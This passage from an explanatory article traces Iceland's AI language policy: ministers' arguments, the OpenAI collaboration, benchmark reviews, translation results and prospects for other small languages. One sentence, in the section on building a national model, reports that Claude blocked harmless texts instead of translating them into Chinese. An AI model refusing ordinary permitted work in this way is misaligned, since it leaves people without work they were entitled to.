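That advice is sensible, but it weakens the promise of a model for everyone, because the communities most likely to end up on the wrong side of the "AI divide" are also the least able to pay for the Icelandic approach. To address this, the ministry proposed shared funding and tools, but it named no budget, timetable or organisation to run the project, and no company that had agreed to its requests.

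### Since leaving office

Lilja has made no known statement on AI and language since she left office in December 2024, but her party has a policy on it. The Progressive Party (Framsókn) elected her chair at its congress in Reykjavík on 14 and 15 February 2026. The congress also adopted *Icelandic, Language Technology, and Artificial Intelligence*, which begins with the old warning that English is everywhere and that technology has changed the language environment in which children grow up. The party then calls for every "revolutionary technological solution" to be available in Icelandic when it reaches the market, and for cooperation with Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others.

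The party also wants a centre for language technology and AI modelled on Nordic examples, as Lilja's steering group recommended in 2024. Her successor as culture minister, Logi Einarsson, has backed a similar plan. The University of Iceland announced a centre at Almannarómur's office that will give companies and institutions easy, free access to computing power and expertise.

### How far did her argument change?

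The change looks larger if one counts her ministry's words as hers. The table keeps them apart.

| | Lilja, 2018–2021 | Lilja, 2022–2023 | Her ministry, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Devices and media in English, especially for children | None named for Icelandic; AI may affect societies for good or ill (November 2023) | AI trained mostly on English; a monoculture and an "AI divide" |
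| Role of companies | They should add Icelandic; Disney's failure to do so is "unacceptable" (February 2021) | Partners: "Collaboration is key" (March 2023) | Partners with a list of things to do |
| What Iceland offers | Nothing in the quoted parts of the letters | Public funding and work on language technology (May 2022, March 2023) | Open data, benchmarks and a method for others to follow |
| Whom the argument covers | Icelandic | Icelandic, or "a language such as Icelandic" | All smaller languages and their cultures |

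Her words show a clear change in how she addressed companies and in what she said Iceland could give them. It is less certain that her worry had eased, since her tone would naturally differ between complaining in 2021 to companies that had left Icelandic out and celebrating in 2023 with one that had included it. The November 2023 action plan suggests that she was still worried.

Lilja had already turned to technology as a remedy, setting aside 2.4 billion krónur for it in 2018. Speech recognition and machine translation were already forms of AI, though she seldom called them that. By 2023, however, a leading company, OpenAI, had accepted Iceland's help and produced something the public could try. If Apple had agreed in 2022 and OpenAI had not, she might well have presented phones as the opportunity instead.

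The least certain part of the change is whether she extended her view from Icelandic to all small languages. Her government and ministry made the argument for all small languages while she was responsible for language technology, and nothing suggests that she disagreed. But her own recorded statements on AI from these years focus on the future of Icelandic.

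## Does including a small language in AI help to preserve it?

When Lilja said in 2023 that AI could help the future speak Icelandic, she assumed that if a company includes Icelandic, its model will be good at it, and that a good model keeps people using the language. Researchers have since tested models' Icelandic in many ways, but there is very little evidence on whether the models affect which language Icelanders use.

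### What Iceland gave OpenAI

Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, Miðeind's chief executive, first assembled the 40 volunteers to correct GPT-4's answers. They gave the model a prompt, chose the best of its four answers and edited it into an ideal one. OpenAI then trained the model further on the results. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

According to OpenAI, RLHF got results with just 100 examples. Þorsteinsson's team had earlier trained GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, and it still could not write correct Icelandic. This comparison overstates the benefit of RLHF, because the model had also changed, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A hundred corrected answers are too few to teach a language with millions of word forms, so they can only draw out what a model has already learned from its training text, and GPT-4 had learned far more than GPT-3.

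The early results were mixed. Asked for Donald Duck's Icelandic name, GPT-3 made one up and ChatGPT answered that it was the same as in English, but GPT-4 correctly answered "Andrés Önd". After one round of RLHF, GPT-4 could explain that Icelandic babies often nap outside in their prams, but it wrote "fersk hrein vindur" for "fresh clean wind", using feminine adjectives with a masculine noun.

Iceland then supplied text. According to its Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, OpenAI had received more than 4 billion words of good Icelandic by September 2024 and used them in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model. The text probably mattered more than the volunteers' corrections, since a model learns its vocabulary and grammar mainly from text. Miðeind also supplied benchmarks that showed OpenAI's developers where the models were weak, and scores rose gradually with each update.

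GPT-4o's larger token list mattered because extra tokens require more computation and can raise the price. If a document takes 1,000 tokens in English and 2,000 in Icelandic, a model compares each token with the others, making about one million comparisons (1,000 × 1,000) for the English version and four million (2,000 × 2,000) for the Icelandic. The rest of the computation only doubles, so the total grows by a factor of between two and four, nearer two for short texts. Companies that charge by the token would charge twice as much for the Icelandic version.

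The factor of two is only an illustration. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, compared token use in 30 languages, including Icelandic, and found that European languages close to English needed only about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English. At that ratio, the part of the computation that grows with the square of length would be 21 per cent larger than for English, instead of 300 per cent. A better token list reduces the computation needed to process a language, but the model still has to learn the language from text.

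### How good is the models' Icelandic?

By June 2025 the best models could read Icelandic very well and inflect it fairly well, but they knew much less about Iceland. The table gives the scores of the top model on Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* that month. Its average was 82.6 out of 100. The last column shows how far each test can be trusted, based on a review by Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*

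| Test | Top model's score | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 93.9 | Rather few valid items; signs of machine translation |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge-IS) | 93.9 | Machine-translated; 55 per cent of the sample valid |
| Filling gaps by common sense (WinoGrande-IS) | 92.8 | Translated by people; no severely flawed items in the sample |
| Inflecting adjectives with nouns | 90.8 | Not reviewed |
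| Spotting sentences with grammatical errors | 71.5 | Only 20 sentences reviewed |
| Icelandic culture and history (WikiQA-IS) | 52.7 | Checked by people; some errors remain |

The score for spotting errors is worse than it looks, because guessing would get about 50. The score for culture and history comes from GPT-4o rating each answer as poor, fair or excellent, so it is not a percentage of correct answers.

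Three of the reviewers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, checked samples from twelve tests. In the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, they found no valid items among 250. One question in Belebele, which was supposedly translated by humans, offered the bird *kalkúnn* ("turkey") as an answer where the country was meant. A machine-translated science question turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson. Ingimundarson and colleagues advise against machine-translated tests that nobody has checked. In 2024 the ministry had recommended using machine translation to make some benchmarks, though it added that people might need to correct the results.

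The review did not measure how much these flaws affect how models rank. A model can often guess what a badly translated question means, so the scores still separate strong models from weak ones. But they are poor evidence that a model understands natural Icelandic. Researchers have begun to build tests from Icelandic material instead. *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson, 2025) presents the first linguistic test that native speakers wrote by hand, and reports that the best models still had room for improvement. *Icelandic Math Eval* (Einarsson, Haraldsson and colleagues) collects 1,027 problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions.

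Translation is a more practical measure because people can judge the result. At a large annual conference on machine translation in 2024, judges gave human translations from English into Icelandic 93.1 points out of 100. The best automatic system got 84.9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 81.9. *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a human translator came first again in 2025, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the models still made up Icelandic words and wrote ungrammatical sentences.

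Newer models translate better, but they are still weak at noticing bad grammar. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models released up to June 2026. For each language, linguists wrote sentences testing points of grammar absent from English and kept 100 that had fooled several models. Half contained an error. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 68 per cent of the sentences correctly across the 30 languages, and most models did little better than chance. The models more often accepted bad sentences than rejected good ones. The test is deliberately hard, so this does not mean a third of what a model writes is wrong, but a model can write fluently and still be poor at spotting errors.

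### How much did the collaboration matter?

The improvement in AI models' Icelandic since 2023 cannot all come from the work with OpenAI, because other companies' models improved too. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 47.4 on Miðeind's leaderboard. Models of the same size based on Llama 3.1, which Meta released three months later, averaged about 58, and their inflection score rose from 24 to 46. Meta had no known project on Icelandic like OpenAI's. Google had none either when Iceland planned its 2024–2026 programme, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at translating into Icelandic in 2025.

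This does not show that Iceland's effort was wasted. The Icelandic text was free for anyone to use, so it may have helped Google and Meta as well. Targeted training also makes a clear difference in small models. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) compares programs that analyse text, some of them trained specially on Icelandic. On a test of telling grammatical sentences from corrupted ones, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the Icelandic model IceBERT scored 73.6. A model trained on a great many languages, without special attention to Icelandic, scored 50.1. The two were much closer at labelling parts of speech and recognising names. (Ingimundarson and colleagues found flaws in this grammar test, too, but both models took the same one.)

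A model that is better in English isn't always better in a small language. Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models. In June 2026, Údarás na Gaeltachta reported in *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* that Gemini 3 Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 3 Pro in Irish. But Claude Opus 4.8 was better at Irish than any earlier Claude model tested, so newer models are not always worse at small languages.

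The best test would be to train the same model with and without Iceland's 4 billion words, but no such comparison is known. Judging by the rest of the evidence, general progress in AI probably accounts for most of the improvement, while Icelandic text and tests made it sooner and larger. Burkert and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.86) across 29 languages between how well models translate a language and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Icelandic makes up 0.038 per cent of the collection. Maltese has less than a tenth of that share, but models translate it far better than its share predicts, perhaps because it is an official EU language with many professional translations. This supports Iceland's decision to pay for good text.

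### Do people keep using the language?

Lilja served in the governments of Katrín Jakobsdóttir, who was prime minister from 2017 to 2024. In November 2025 Katrín told *The Guardian* that Icelandic could disappear in as little as a generation. She pointed out that people were reading less in Icelandic and that English surrounded young people on social media and elsewhere. She thought AI was making this worse, because companies train their models mainly on English.

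Katrín's description of the pressure on young people fits what Rögnvaldsson had found, but the evidence does not support her timescale. For Icelandic to vanish in a generation, most parents would have to stop speaking it to their children, and there is no sign of that. Her warning makes more sense if applied to a more plausible danger, that Icelanders will keep speaking Icelandic at home but increasingly read, play and work in English.

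There is some evidence that young people's Icelandic reading has got worse. In the OECD's PISA tests, which 15-year-olds take in the language of their school, Iceland's average reading score fell from 474 in 2018 to 436 in 2022. English may have contributed, but the mathematics score fell almost as far, from 495 to 459, and the pandemic disrupted schooling between the two tests. PISA did not measure how much English the pupils used.

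None of this shows how AI affects people's choice of language. The most useful evidence would be how often Icelanders of different ages write to chatbots in Icelandic, and whether they switch from English as the models improve, but no such figures are known. In Rögnvaldsson's survey, most teenagers could imagine giving voice commands in English, but they answered before any assistant understood Icelandic. They may have preferred English, or just adapted to what was available.

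Good Icelandic models remove one reason to use English. A shop can put an Icelandic chatbot on its website, and a pupil can ask for an explanation in Icelandic. But the models could also reduce the need for Icelandic. The ministry hoped translation would open Icelandic services to people who speak Icelandic as a second language, about 18 per cent of the population, but the same tools would make it easier to live in Iceland without learning the language. A teenager who gets equally good answers in both languages may still choose English because the videos and games they are asking about are in English.

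Poor Icelandic from AI models could itself harm the language. In a test set built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations, Ingimundarson and colleagues found that the model had invented feminine forms that do not exist when asked for masculine and feminine versions of job titles. An adult would recognize these mistakes, but a child might not. Such text also ends up online, where companies may collect it to train the next models. In a language with little digital text, it takes fewer bad translations to affect what later models learn.

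Iceland has nevertheless begun to bring AI into schools. In November 2025 its education ministry and Anthropic announced a pilot to give hundreds of teachers access to Claude for preparing lessons and other tasks. Teachers are sensible first users because they can correct the Icelandic before pupils see it. But Ingólfsdóttir and her colleagues published their finding about the newer Claude models the same month, so Iceland would do well to test each new version's Icelandic before teachers switch to it.

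### Should Iceland build its own model?

Relying on foreign models has already caused Miðeind problems. In its translation system, Erlendur, a language model developed abroad analyses the text, looks up difficult words in an English–Icelandic dictionary and then translates. Miðeind's own software then corrects the grammar. In 2025 the system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could not produce Icelandic closing quotation marks and was close to being withdrawn. In another part of the competition, Claude also returned the message "Content blocked" instead of translating harmless texts into Chinese.

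Miðeind switched to GPT-4.1 for the Chinese texts, and later moved the whole system to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Erlendur came third in translation into Icelandic, just ahead of GPT-4.1, while Claude 4 on its own came somewhere between eighth and tenth. Nobody entered Claude 3.5 on its own, so it is unclear how much the dictionary and grammar correction added. But the results do show that a small company can use foreign models without depending on any one of them, though it still needs at least one foreign company to offer a model that is good at Icelandic.

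In 2026 this became a public argument about sovereignty. In March Logi Einarsson, the culture minister, defined AI sovereignty as a nation's ability to develop, host and influence AI. In June Haukur Arnþórsson (2026) argued in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* ("Public data are a national resource") that the state must create its own language model. In July Hafsteinn Einarsson (2026) argued in *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* that Iceland does not need to buy AI sovereignty from abroad.

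Taking the three parts of Logi Einarsson's definition separately makes these positions easier to judge. Iceland has already had some influence on OpenAI's training data and token list. It could host a model that a foreign company has released for anyone to download. Nobody abroad could then withdraw the model or block its answers, and sensitive public records could stay in the country. Such models are improving. By June 2026, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 was among the top five in Irish, ahead of several closed models.

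Developing a large model from scratch is much harder to justify. On Miðeind's leaderboard in June 2025, the best model listed as having fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 36, while the top model averaged 82.6. Small Icelandic models are still worth building for narrower jobs such as checking grammar. *Beyond IceBERT* presents open ones with up to a billion parameters, but they analyse text and cannot hold a conversation. For a chatbot, Iceland would probably get more for its money by adapting an open foreign model with Icelandic text.

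Policy has continued to develop since Lilja left office. The government has an AI action plan for 2025–2027, and a report with 69 proposals followed in 2026. Þorláksson (2026) reports in *Boðar fyrstu lögin og reglurnar gagnvart gervigreind* ("Announces the first laws and rules on AI") that in September 2026 the culture minister announced Iceland's first AI laws for that winter, though he thought a common international framework would be best.

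### Who owns the text?

A state-built model would need Icelandic books as much as a foreign one does, so it would not settle the question of authors' rights. The writers' union agreed to the use of shuffled, anonymous fragments, which are long enough for a model to learn grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of literary style, but too short for anyone to reconstruct a novel.

The compromise protects authors better against copying than against competition. A model that has learned from many Icelandic novels could write a passable new one without repeating any of them. Removing authors' names makes it harder to request a particular writer's style, but the style remains in the text. The compromise also limits the model, which cannot learn from fragments how a plot develops over 300 pages. The agreement covers only manuscripts that authors contribute, so it cannot prevent companies from using copies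 they find elsewhere. Even so, it gave Iceland literary text that it could hardly have got otherwise, and authors could choose whether to take part.

### Could it work for Faroese, Greenlandic or Sámi?

Faroese has the best chance of the three because it is closely related to Icelandic and the Scandinavian languages, so models can apply much of what they have learned from those languages to it. The Faroese approach is also cheaper than Iceland's. In *Rethinking Low-Resource MT*, Scalvini, Debess and colleagues (2025) trained an open translation model from Meta, with only 1.3 billion parameters, on about 100,000 short English sentences that people had translated into Faroese. They then added 70,000 sentence pairs translated by another AI model.

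On an automatic test, Scalvini and colleagues' model came second to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and beat GPT-4o, which is far larger. Two Faroese linguists then compared four systems on recent texts. They also preferred Claude, mainly because it left out less of the content. Omissions aside, the small model made about as many errors as Claude. It can run on ordinary commercial hardware, and the researchers released it for anyone to use. So a community of some 50,000 people can get good translation without persuading a large company to cooperate, but it would not get a chatbot, because the model only translates.

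Greenlandic is harder to include because it is unrelated to the Nordic languages and builds very long words that can carry the meaning of a whole sentence, so training on Danish or Icelandic helps a model little. RLHF with a hundred examples works only if a model can already write several plausible answers to choose from. AI could also fill the internet with bad Greenlandic. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that people who did not speak the language had written almost all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, often with machine translation. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

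The Sámi languages also face a political difficulty. Several languages, most with very few speakers, are spread across Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. No single government has the same reason to pay for them as Iceland has for Icelandic, or could send a minister to speak for all of them. Ingimundarson and colleagues report a warning from Linda Wiechetek, who works on software for Sámi, and her colleagues that developers who do not know an Indigenous language may miss systematic errors. In the worst cases, a model's output may mean the opposite of the original text. A Sámi version of the Icelandic method would therefore have to begin with paying speakers to write and check text, well before anyone contacted OpenAI.
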